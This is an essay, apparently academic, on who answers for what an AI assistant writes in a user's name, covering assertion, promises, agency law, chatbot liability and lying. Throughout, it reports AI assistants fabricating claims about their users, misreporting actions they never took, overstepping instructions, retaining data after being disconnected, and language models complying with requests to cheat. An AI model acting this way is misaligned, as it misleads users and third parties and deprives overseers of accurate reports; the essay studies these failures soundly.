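In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity system for AI agents, designed partly to keep owners from denying responsibility for what their agents did. The system would tie an agent's actions cryptographically to a human principal. This would make it hard for Maya to deny that the assistant was hers, but she could still deny that she had meant to say anything about the figures.

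Maya could have given a narrower instruction or asked to see drafts, but she chose the broad instruction because it saved her time. She also knows what she did on Monday, so she can compare the message with the facts. The client can't make that comparison and has no reason to think anyone needs to. So it is fair to expect Maya to look for mistakes and correct them promptly, if possible before the client acts on them. If she doesn't look, she can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know about a message that was in her sent folder all week.

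If Maya takes credit whenever the assistant reassures clients about the progress of her work, she is treating such reassurances as part of its job. She can't then deny that they were part of its job when one turns out to be false.

Neglecting this duty doesn't necessarily make the sentence Maya's assertion. If the assistant invented the check and Maya never read the message, it seems more accurate to say that she never claimed to have checked the figures but is to blame for leaving the client with a false belief. Lackey would probably disagree, because on her view a spokesperson who does the job badly still speaks for the principal. That view is persuasive when the assistant garbles something Maya told it, but harder to accept when it makes up something about her own conduct. Either way, Maya has to correct the message. She can truthfully tell the client that she should have kept an eye on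 her assistant, but saying that she misremembered what she did on Monday would be another falsehood.

### How much checking is reasonable

Maya could fulfil the duty by reading every message, but then she would hardly need the assistant. How much less checking would be enough depends partly on what kinds of mistakes assistants make and how easily people notice them.

Mittal and colleagues sorted the failures described in the Reddit posts they collected into 23 categories. They drew up a first list from 120 posts, used a language model to search for kinds of failure they had missed, and had a model classify the whole collection, which ran from January 2025 to June 2026. In a comparison with human judgements, the model was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures. The posts it picked out contained 6,623 separate failures. In 13.0 percent of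 these the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 10.3 percent it reported actions it had never taken, in 7.5 percent it went beyond the task, and in 4.2 percent it took a consequential step without asking.

An assistant's false reports are especially awkward for someone with a duty to check on it, because the easiest way to check is to ask the assistant what it did. One user complained that an agent had denied being able to email anyone even though it was connected to Gmail. A user who believed the denial would have no reason to look at her sent mail.

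In the follow-up, each user rated written scenarios for five of the categories, and the most serious failures seemed the hardest to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). These included reporting actions that the agent hadn't taken and taking consequential steps without asking. Many users hadn't experienced the failures they rated, so they were partly guessing. Those who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than those who merely found it plausible, so such failures may be less hidden than the correlation suggests. But users who never noticed a failure couldn't report having experienced it.

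It would therefore be unfair to blame Maya for every mistake she misses, but she can reasonably be expected to read some of the messages themselves instead of relying on the assistant's account of them. One participant, a programmer, had learned to do the equivalent and always inspected an agent's code changes before accepting them. Maya should start with messages that describe what she has done or commit her to something. If she has no time even for that, she should authorize the assistant to do less.

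How soon Maya looks matters too. Vogel cites a public record of AI agent incidents, started by the security firm Manifold, which lists 59 since July 2025. Half took 70 days or more to come to light. Most don't appear to have been emails to clients, but if Maya took that long to notice an error, her client would get the correction about ten weeks after the message.

### Whose name the system records

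If Maya and the client disagree about where the message came from, they might check the mail service's records, but what those show depends on how the assistant got access to her account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the assistant uses Maya's own login, or clicks through the mail program's screens as she would. The service can't tell the two of them apart, so its log shows only that Maya sent a message. As a technical term, "impersonation" doesn't imply that anyone meant to deceive.

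Delegation takes more steps. Maya signs in and approves the assistant's request for particular powers, such as reading her calendar and sending mail. A server then issues an access token, a piece of data that the assistant presents to the mail service with each request. One field in the token names Maya as the person who delegated the authority, and another names the assistant as the one acting on it. The mail service checks whether the token permits the action and can then record both names in its log.

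Such a record would settle some disputes. If Maya suggested that a stranger had broken into her account, the log could show that her own assistant had sent the message with permission she had granted. That permission doesn't prove that she endorsed the content, because the token would have been the same if the message had said "I haven't looked at the figures". Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send emails in the user's name. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of his agents shared the same connections, so the agent that posted his finances had the access to do so even though he had told it not to.

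Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says that the company may use people's information to "plan and complete tasks on your behalf", and that this may include engaging third parties. Someone who accepts these terms can expect the assistant to contact other people, but she hasn't thereby agreed to anything it tells them.

This gap remains even if an assistant may exercise its user's entitlements. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that people who are entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an AI agent. Following Hobbes and Locke, they hold that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises the principal's. This is convincing about access. If Maya may look at a supplier's prices, it is hard to see why her assistant may not look at them for her. She is also entitled to tell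 her client about the figures, and the assistant can exercise that entitlement too, but the entitlement doesn't help it find out what she wants to tell the client.

Payment systems get closer to recording endorsement. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a general instruction and later signs her approval of a specific purchase. A mail service could ask Maya to sign the exact text of each message. But the protocol also lets the agent generate the second approval itself, if the user has authorised the purchase in advance and the agent has met her conditions exactly. Software can't check whether Maya would stand behind a sentence the way it can check whether a television costs less than $500. Asking her every time has a drawback too, because people who get too many requests start to approve them by reflex, and her signature might then show only that she had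 clicked a button.

A mandate also has to end when the user wants it to. Claire Vo, another of Instinct's testers, disconnected the assistant from her Google account but still received a summary of her inbox hours later. According to The AI Downside, the assistant told her it had kept copies of her emails. In South's view, withdrawing authority is a largely unsolved problem when an agent has passed some of it to other agents. If Maya dismisses her assistant on Tuesday, a second agent it had engaged might still write to the client on Wednesday. That agent would have no authority from her, but the client would see only her name and could not know this.

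### What the client can find out or contest

Better records mainly help Maya and the companies whose software she uses. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked at what people outside an agent system can learn about it, including people who never chose to use it. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents and recorded which safeguards each one clearly described. Of these documents, 46 were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineers' notes and governance frameworks.

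| Safeguard | Documents that clearly described it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| A record of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

The only document that described a way to challenge an action was about AI system design in general, not a particular agent. Yet 30 of the 63 clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties. These counts are limited because one person did most of the coding, the researchers deliberately chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and many of the papers were about something else. Companies may also have safeguards that they don't describe in public, but those are of little use to someone who wants to complain and can't find out about them.

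Shi and DiFranzo recommend placing checkpoints before actions that are hard to reverse, and sending an email is one of these. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but once the client has read the email, Maya can only send a correction.

Maya's client is better off than many outsiders, because the message came with a name and an address. The client can reply, "Did you check these yourself?" But the reply goes to an inbox that the assistant manages, and the assistant may answer "Yes, on Monday" in Maya's name. The client would then have two messages saying that Maya had checked the figures, neither of them written by her. Shi and DiFranzo describe the general problem, which is that the system that took an action may also write the justification for it. Maya's duty to correct helps the client only if questions about earlier messages reach her personally. She could tell the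 assistant to forward them to her unanswered.

### When both sides use assistants

The client may have an assistant too, in which case two programs exchange the messages, each supposed to represent a person. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied how well language models coordinate in conversations like this. They see this coordination as partly a question of whether assistants can represent their users faithfully.

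The researchers had pairs of models play a game with a shared stock of resources, such as wood and stone. Each model earned points by completing private projects that required certain mixtures of resources. In each round, the models could send up to five messages each, and then each placed an order without seeing the other's. If the two orders together exceeded the supply of any resource, neither model earned anything. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) played 720 games of four rounds each (2,880 rounds). The researchers used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information, so the difficulty of the puzzles couldn't explain the failures.

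Communication helped a great deal. When the two sides' goals conflicted most, the pairs achieved 63.2 percent of the best possible joint score, compared with 18.0 percent in games without messages. But they still ordered more than the supply in 15.7 percent of rounds. A language model labelled the transcripts and identified an abandoned agreement in 17.1 percent of all rounds and in 41.7 percent of the rounds where orders exceeded the supply, though its labels matched those of human readers only moderately well. Sometimes a model proposed a division of the resources, then worked out a new one when it placed its order, without referring to its proposal. When the researchers told one pair of models about each other's projects from the start, the share of rounds with an abandoned agreement only fell from 14.8 to 13.8 percent, so missing information was probably not the main cause.

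The models in the game weren't acting for anyone, and none was a flagship model, so these percentages don't measure how often the assistants now on sale misrepresent their users. But Maya would have trouble catching the failure by reading her sent mail. The assistant might write "You will have the corrected report by Friday", which might be exactly what she wanted to say, and then fill her Thursday and Friday with other work. To notice this, she would have to compare the messages with her calendar.

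Suppose Maya's assistant sends the two sentences, and the client's assistant thanks it and moves a board meeting to the following Monday. Neither Maya nor the client reads either message. Has anyone asserted anything?

A person can assert something that nobody hears or reads. Bill asserted that the station was closed even though Lisa had left the room, and if Maya dictated the sentences, she asserted them even if nobody ever opens the email. The client can also delegate receiving messages, as people do with a secretary, and telling a secretary something is often a way of telling the boss. So if Maya's instruction was "confirm the deadline", she has asserted that the report will come by Friday and has arguably told the client, although the client doesn't know it yet.

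Suppose Maya told her assistant only to keep her clients happy, and the client told theirs only to deal with suppliers. The date might still count as an arrangement, if both people had authorized their assistants to make one. But it is hard to find anyone who asserted that Maya checked the figures. She didn't say it or ask anyone to say it, and if her assistant can't answer for what it writes, the assistant didn't assert it either. Even so, the client's assistant may store the sentence as a fact and plan around it. If the client reads the sentence a few days later, that won't make it something Maya said. The first person to assert it may be the client, who finds it while preparing for the board meeting and repeats it there in good faith.

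## Promises and agreements an AI makes in someone's name

When Maya's assistant and the client's assistant agree between themselves on a Friday deadline, nobody may have asserted that Maya checked the figures, but there may still be a deadline. Companies' computers were ordering goods from one another long before language models existed, and the law treats many of those orders as contracts. But being bound by a contract isn't quite the same as making a promise, and it is less clear whether Maya has promised the client anything.

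### Why a promise is harder to delegate

If Maya authorises her assistant to say that she checked the figures, the statement is already true or false when it goes out, and she only has to answer for it. If she authorises it to promise a corrected report by Friday, she also has to make the corrections. The assistant can't do the work that the client is paying Maya to do. Promises such as "I'll send you the file at six" are easier to delegate because the assistant can keep them itself.

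A promise is also harder to take back. If the statement about the figures is false, Maya can withdraw it by telling the client so, but only the client can release her from a promise she no longer intends to keep. An assistant that can promise on her behalf can therefore give other people a say over how she spends her week.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, rules out delegated promises. Burgess applies Promise Theory, a framework first developed for software, whose main principle is that an agent can make promises only about itself. In this framework a promise is any signal of what something will do, so the shape of a door handle counts as a promise that it will open a door. The principle is right about what each agent can control, since the assistant can't make Maya work on Thursday. But that doesn't mean the assistant can't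 give her a duty to work then. Someone with my power of attorney can't make me leave my house, but if she sells it, I have to go. Burgess also makes the receiver of a service responsible for securing it, for instance by lining up a second supplier. That is good advice for engineers whose servers fail, but it would give Maya's client little basis for a complaint on Saturday.

### Binding oneself and raising expectations

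Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. Joseph Raz held that promising exercises a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another by communicating the intention to change it. In his view, someone who promises communicates an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. David Owens also thinks people can bind themselves at will. He thinks this power is worth having because a promise gives its recipient authority over the promiser, whom only the recipient can release. According to Owens, people value this authority for its own sake, and they also value information about what will happen.

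T. M. Scanlon thought promises could bind us without any special power to create obligations. On his account, I have to do what I promised because I deliberately led you to expect it, knowing you wanted to be assured of it, and we both understood this. Scanlon also defended weaker duties for less deliberate cases. We must take care not to give people false expectations about what we will do if they stand to lose by relying on them. If we have led someone to expect something, even through carelessness, we must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss, which might mean warning them in time, compensating them, or doing the thing after all.

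Suppose Maya told her assistant to settle delivery dates with her clients, and it sent one of them the message "You will have the corrected report by Friday" without showing her. On a power account, she has promised, because she intended to bind herself to whatever reasonable date the assistant chose, and it communicated that intention to the client. This assumes that a person can exercise the power to promise through a representative, but we let people sell houses that way, and it is hard to see why promising a report should be different.

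Scanlon's main principle fits this case less well. Maya wanted her clients to feel assured, but she doesn't know that this client expects anything on Friday, so the expectation isn't mutually known. One could extend the principle to cover people who deliberately arrange for others to get assurances. Otherwise, she owes the client only care and protection from loss until she learns of the date. The power account seems to fit better. If Maya delegated the setting of dates, it would be strange if she could delay her duty to deliver by not opening her sent mail.

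Suppose Maya told the assistant only to arrange meetings, and it promised the report anyway. On a power account she has promised nothing, because she never meant to bind herself to a delivery date. But under Scanlon's weaker duties, if she was careless in letting the assistant write to clients unsupervised, she ought to warn this client as soon as she learns what happened, and perhaps compensate the client for any loss. A defender of the power account can accept these duties but would deny that they come from a promise.

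The accounts also differ when a client doesn't believe the date. If Maya's reports are always late, the client may read "Friday" and plan for the following Wednesday. On a power account, the promise still binds her, and the client can insist on Friday. On Scanlon's account, she hasn't assured the client of anything, so his main principle gives her no duty. The accounts differ in the same way when two assistants agree on a date that neither user reads. If each assistant had authority to make arrangements, a power account can treat the date as promised and accepted, but on Scanlon's account nobody yet expects the report.

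Critics call Scanlon's account circular because the client expects the report on the grounds that Maya has a duty to deliver it, so the expectation can't create that duty. Assistants partly avoid this problem, because a good record gives the client a reason to expect the report that doesn't depend on any duty. But the client could trust a railway timetable for the same reason, and a reliable forecast of Maya's behaviour isn't a promise from her.

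### Promising and predicting

An assistant that can see Maya's calendar and her past deadlines may well be better than she is at predicting when she will finish. "You will have the corrected report by Friday" could be such a prediction. It gives the client much the same information as a promise would, but not the authority that Owens describes. Suppose another customer offers Maya an urgent job on Wednesday. If the assistant only predicted that she would deliver, she may take the job, though she ought to tell the client that the prediction no longer holds. If she promised through the assistant, she has to ask the client to release her.

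An openly labelled assistant can make clear whether it is giving a forecast or a promise. "Maya's calendar suggests Friday, but she hasn't confirmed it" is plainly a forecast. The client doesn't know that an assistant wrote the unread message in Maya's name, so they can't take it as the assistant's forecast, and it sounds like a promise from Maya.

If Friday passes without a report, who owes the client an apology depends on which of these things happened. If Maya promised through the assistant, she owes one for being late, even if she never knew about the date. Her ignorance makes her less blameworthy, but nobody else can apologise for breaking her promise. If the assistant had no authority to give dates, she hasn't broken her word, but she may still owe an apology for letting it write to clients in her name without checking on it. She could then accurately say "I'm sorry you were told Friday",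 which would be evasive if she had promised the date through the assistant. If the assistant had made clear that Friday was only a forecast, a short explanation from Maya would usually be enough. If the assistant notices the missed deadline first and sends an apology in her name that she never reads, she still owes the client whatever apology she owed before.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

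The law of agency deals with people who make agreements for others. An "agent" in this sense is any representative, from an estate agent to an office assistant. Courts in the United States often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law. Under the provisions reprinted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then has *actual authority* to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done.

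Since no instruction covers everything, actual authority includes authority that the principal only implied. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because the delivery was urgent and the boss had not specified a method.

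We can ask the same question about Maya's assistant if we ask what a sensible human assistant would have believed in its place. If the client had asked whether the deadline was still Friday and Maya typed "confirm the deadline", a sensible assistant would think she wanted to confirm Friday. If she typed only "keep my clients happy", the assistant might feel free to send reassuring messages but hesitate to commit her to a new date. A principal may regret giving an agent wide discretion, but as Desai and Riedl note, she is still bound by what the agent reasonably does with it.

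*Apparent authority* depends instead on what the principal has led the other side to believe. Suppose Maya wrote to the client last week that her assistant would be in touch about dates, then privately told the assistant not to promise anything without asking her. If the assistant promises Friday anyway, it has no actual authority, but the client can still hold Maya to the date. Maya's message gave the client good reason to think the assistant could agree to one, and the client couldn't see the private limit. The assistant can't create apparent authority by itself, because the client's belief has to be traceable to something Maya did. The signature "Maya's assistant" is not enough if it is the client's only evidence.

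The unread message in Maya's own name doesn't fit this rule well. Lawyers are used to agents who conceal that they have a principal, and Desai and Riedl explain that such an agent also becomes a party to the contract. Maya's client, however, knows about the principal but not the agent, and so can't believe that the assistant has authority. A court would probably not excuse Maya on that ground, because she gave the assistant the account that made its message look like hers.

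Under the third rule, *ratification*, a principal can accept an unauthorised act afterwards, and the law then treats it as authorised from the start. She can do this in words or by conduct, but normally only if she knows the important facts. She also has to accept the whole transaction. If the assistant offered Friday delivery in return for a rush fee, and Maya keeps the fee after learning of this, she has accepted the date too. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured the wrong prices that his AI sales and customer service tools had quoted to customers.

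Desai and Riedl point out that nobody could safely deal with agents if principals could keep an agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones. Principals would suffer too, since they use agents to do more business than they could alone. This is the legal version of the complaint that Maya takes credit for her assistant's welcome messages but disowns the rest.

When none of these rules applies, a human agent who claimed authority she lacked usually has to compensate the client herself, which an AI assistant can't do.

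### Why US law treats the program as a tool

The rules of agency apply to Maya's assistant only by analogy, because the Restatement doesn't count a computer program as an agent. An agent has to be a person who agrees to act for the principal, owes her loyalty and care, and can be sued by her for failing in these duties. The Restatement treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and if it malfunctions in a way the user didn't expect, the legal consequences are the same as for any other tool.

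Treating the assistant as a tool can be harsher on Maya than treating it as her agent. An agent's promise may not bind the principal if it goes beyond the agent's authority, so the agency rules would give Maya a defence if the assistant promised something no sensible person would have thought she wanted. A tool has no authority to exceed, so she would have to look for a defence elsewhere, for instance in the law of mistake, which mainly helps people whose mistake the other side should have noticed.

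Scholars have drawn on agency law without treating programs as legal agents. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion they have and whose interests they serve. The usual ways of controlling human agents, such as rewards, monitoring and penalties, may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl agree that importing the rules directly would be a mistake. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and would use software to prevent many of them, for example by limiting what an assistant can do through its interfaces with other services. Such limits are useful for purchases, since a shop's system can refuse an order above $500, but an email program can't easily detect that a sentence promises a report.

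The District of Columbia and every American state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act dates from 1999 and uses the term "electronic agent" to mean a tool. Minnesota's version, published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

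So if Maya's assistant and the client's assistant agree on a rush fee for delivery by Friday, neither side can get out of the agreement just by showing that no human read the messages. The Act doesn't guarantee a contract, because the ordinary rules still determine the terms and whether the parties agreed on enough to form one. It also covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings, so it doesn't apply if Maya's assistant accepts a dinner invitation from her sister.

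### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on what a chatbot told a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page stating that the bereavement policy did not apply after travel. Moffatt booked two one-way flights for $1,630.36 in total and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but it refused the refund.

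Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed to the page with the correct policy, but Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one against the other.

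The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which meant that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. It didn't find that the airline had promised a refund or that the chatbot had made a contract. Moffatt got $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare, taxes included. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Nobody had to decide whether there was a promise, but the damages equaled what the airline would have paid if it had promised a refund and kept the promise.

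The case concerned a company's chatbot answering the public on the company's own site, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Still, Maya would fail if she argued that her assistant was responsible for itself, since an email account is at least as closely connected to its owner as a website is to an airline. She could more easily resist a finding of carelessness. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, whereas Maya could argue that she had taken reasonable care if she had chosen a well-tested assistant and regularly read what it sent. That would help her against a claim like Moffatt's but not against one for breach of contract, where care is usually no excuse.

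### Newer rules for automated agreements

The United Nations commission on international trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and has published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law becomes law only where a state enacts it. Like the American Act, it prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. It covers carrying out a contract as well as making one, so it could apply to a date that Maya's assistant gives under a contract she already has.

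The Model Law attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This person needn't know about the individual step, and an unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution. UNCITRAL's guide describes such systems as tools with no will of their own. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to tell what a user intended or knew, perhaps from how the system was programmed and when the user put it to work, but left this to the courts.

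States can add an optional article under which the other party may not rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This wouldn't help Maya with the promise of "Friday", because any user of such an assistant could expect it to give a date, and the client had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the assistant had promised the client free reports for life, that would probably meet both conditions.

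In April 2025, members of the European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for European law, adopted its rules for consumers whose digital assistants make contracts for them (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Suppliers would have to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant is about to do, or opt out altogether. The rules also limit when an assistant's action counts as the consumer's if the assistant departs from what people could reasonably expect of it (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). At the webinar, law professor Sophia Tang worried that this would be unfair to traders, who can't predict a stranger's assistant either. Tang also doubted that the rules really differ from agency law, even though they call assistants tools.

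These rules wouldn't help Maya in her dealings with the client, because she is selling her work, not shopping. They would matter if her assistant bought her the wrong television. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) finds that EU consumer law currently gives little specific guidance on who should bear the loss in that case. Online shoppers in the EU must explicitly acknowledge, usually by clicking a button, that an order obliges them to pay, and it isn't clear whether an AI agent can do this for them. Businesses may end up settling such questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of the May 2026 version.

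California's bill AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It bars people who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). They may still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. So if Maya's client sued her in California over a lost board meeting, she couldn't argue that the assistant had acted by itself, but she could argue that its maker was partly to blame. The law does not, however, make the assistant's statement her promise.

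Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a prominent case about a personal agent, is about access. Pattison and colleagues describe a preliminary injunction in the case and think a standard is forming under which an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user. Under that standard, a shop can turn away an agent even if a user has authorised it to shop for her. The standard doesn't settle who is bound if the agent gets in and orders the wrong thing.

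### Whether being bound shows that one promised

On a power account, a person promises only if she intends to bind herself, and a court could hold Maya to Friday without finding that she had that intention. Courts generally judge agreements by how the parties' words and conduct would reasonably appear to each other. The Model Law goes further and attributes an action to a user regardless of her state of mind. A ruling against Maya on either basis therefore wouldn't show that she had made a promise.

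The difference is clearest in the case where she privately told the assistant not to give dates. The client can hold her to Friday because of her earlier email, but she has not promised Friday in Raz's sense. Raz thought the law has good reason to protect people from those who carelessly appear to take on obligations they haven't actually taken on. Scanlon's account is closer to the legal result, since she did lead the client to rely on the assistant. But a court can award the client the value of getting the report on time, which may be more than the client lost by believing the message.

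Over time, the law might make it easier to conclude that Maya has made a promise. Once she knows that courts will hold her to the dates her assistant gives, and she lets it keep giving them, she can hardly say she never expected to be held to one. This is some evidence that she has accepted the commitments, but it isn't proof. Drivers know they will have to pay for any damage they carelessly cause, but they don't promise other drivers anything by setting out.

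People also make promises that no court will enforce. In common-law countries, a promise is usually enforceable only if the other person gives something in return or has relied on it. If Maya tells her assistant to accept her sister's dinner invitations, and it writes "I'll be there on Sunday", she has no legal duty to go. On a power account she has still promised, and if she forgets to check her calendar and misses the dinner, her sister can fairly complain that she broke her word.

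## False statements: whose knowledge counts and who has lied

After the message goes out, Maya can still make "by Friday" come true, but "I checked the figures on Monday" is already either true or false. Suppose it is false. On the usual definition, someone lies if she asserts something she believes to be false, normally in order to deceive. She is negligent if she should have found out that it was false, and merely mistaken if she took reasonable care and was still wrong. We usually apply these words to one person who both knows the facts, or should, and decides to make the statement. When an assistant writes for Maya, one of them may know the facts while the other decides to make the statement.

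### Four ways to arrive at the same false sentence

| What happened | What Maya did | Belief account | Knowledge rule | Commitment account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She told the assistant to say it, knowing it was false | Lied | She presents herself as having a belief she lacks | She breaks it | She has to answer for the statement |
| She set a goal that invited it | Lied if she expected the falsehood and wanted it; otherwise she was probably careless | Insincere only if she meant to convey something like it | She breaks it if she meant to convey something like it | She has to answer if such reports were part of the job she gave the assistant |
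| The assistant invented it | Didn't lie; careless if she had reason to expect inventions | The sentence expresses no belief of hers | It isn't clear that anyone is subject to the rule | She has to correct it but never undertook to defend it |
| She told the assistant to say it, believing it, while its records showed otherwise | Made a mistake, or was careless if she had reason to look | She is sincere | She breaks it, perhaps excusably | She has to answer for it and take it back |

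When Maya orders the AI to say something she doesn't believe, she has clearly lied, even though software typed the sentence. A principal who speaks through someone else is sincere only if she believes what she has them say.

Suppose she tells the assistant, "Don't let the client worry about the figures." She knows that nobody has checked them, and the quickest way to carry out the instruction is to say that somebody has. If she foresaw this and hoped for it, she meant the client to think that she had dealt with the figures, and the assistant's sentence is one way of saying so. Leaving the details to the assistant doesn't excuse her, since on Ludwig's account a principal asserts the gist of what she wanted conveyed. If the possibility never crossed her mind, she hasn't lied, but it is careless to give a system that sometimes makes things up a goal it could achieve by saying something false.

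Many real cases probably fall between these two. Maya half expects the assistant to stretch the truth and would rather not think about it.

### What people do when they can leave the lie to a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments on delegated cheating. In the basic task, a participant privately sees a die roll and reports the result, ten times, and earns one cent for each point reported. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six earns an extra four cents.

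In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a program. Some of those who delegated specified what the program should report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose whether to train it on example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
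|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting the program a goal on a dial | About 15% |

Methods were assigned at random, so most of the people who turned the dial away from accuracy would presumably have reported honestly themselves. Köbis and colleagues explain that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and can avoid it more easily if they never have to spell out the false report. The drop to 75 percent among people who did have to spell it out, which the researchers hadn't expected, suggests that having a machine make the report also makes cheating somewhat easier. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at nearly the same rates.

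Maya doesn't have a dial, and a halfway setting on one is hard to translate into a particular lie. In the third study, which is closer to her situation, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a program. By the writers' own account, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly what the researchers had found with explicit rules. Other people who read the instructions judged that 40 percent asked for it, mostly because they noticed more requests for a little cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A reader can easily see what this participant wants, though the participant can still deny having asked for it.

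In this study, people asked programs to cheat no more often than they asked humans, but the programs were much more likely to comply. Although the researchers recruited 975 people as agents and paid them to follow participants' instructions, most of those told outright to cheat reported honestly instead. Three of the four language models complied with 98 percent of such requests, and the fourth with 79 percent.

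A fourth study repeated the comparison with a tax on participants' earnings. The tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Here people did intend slightly more cheating when they instructed a program, which they wanted to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for a human agent. Programs carried out about 60 percent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, humans carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat fully.

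The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had less effect than a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, and the prohibition worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. That is discouraging, because somebody would have to write a separate prohibition for every kind of lie. Relying on Maya to add one would also be odd, since she left her instruction vague on purpose.

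The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have long since surpassed, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The results about the people giving instructions should hold for longer. The participants were playing for very small sums, and Maya might be more careful with a client's money, though she would also have more to gain. A human secretary given an instruction like hers might ask, "Do you want me to say you've checked them?" Maya would then have to tell the lie or drop it, a choice she avoids if an assistant fills in the sentence without asking.

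### A falsehood that nobody believed to be false

In the third case, Maya asked only for the deadline to be confirmed, and the assistant added the claim that she had checked. Köbis and colleagues mention a commercial example of the same fault, a tool for writing product reviews that turned users' vague guidance into specific but false claims. Maya hasn't lied, because she didn't say or suggest that she had checked anything. It isn't clear that the assistant has lied either, even if we assume that it can make assertions. A liar believes that what she says is false, and the assistant may have had no view about what Maya did on Monday. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech made without regard for the truth "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

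The assistant might instead have had a reason for the sentence. Suppose Maya's calendar says "check figures" for Monday, and the assistant reports the check as done, but she spent the day on something else. The assistant has some evidence for the sentence and none against it. Maya knows that she didn't check the figures but doesn't know that anyone is telling the client she did. A single person who knew everything they knew between them would have lied by sending the message, but more likely she would have deleted the sentence.

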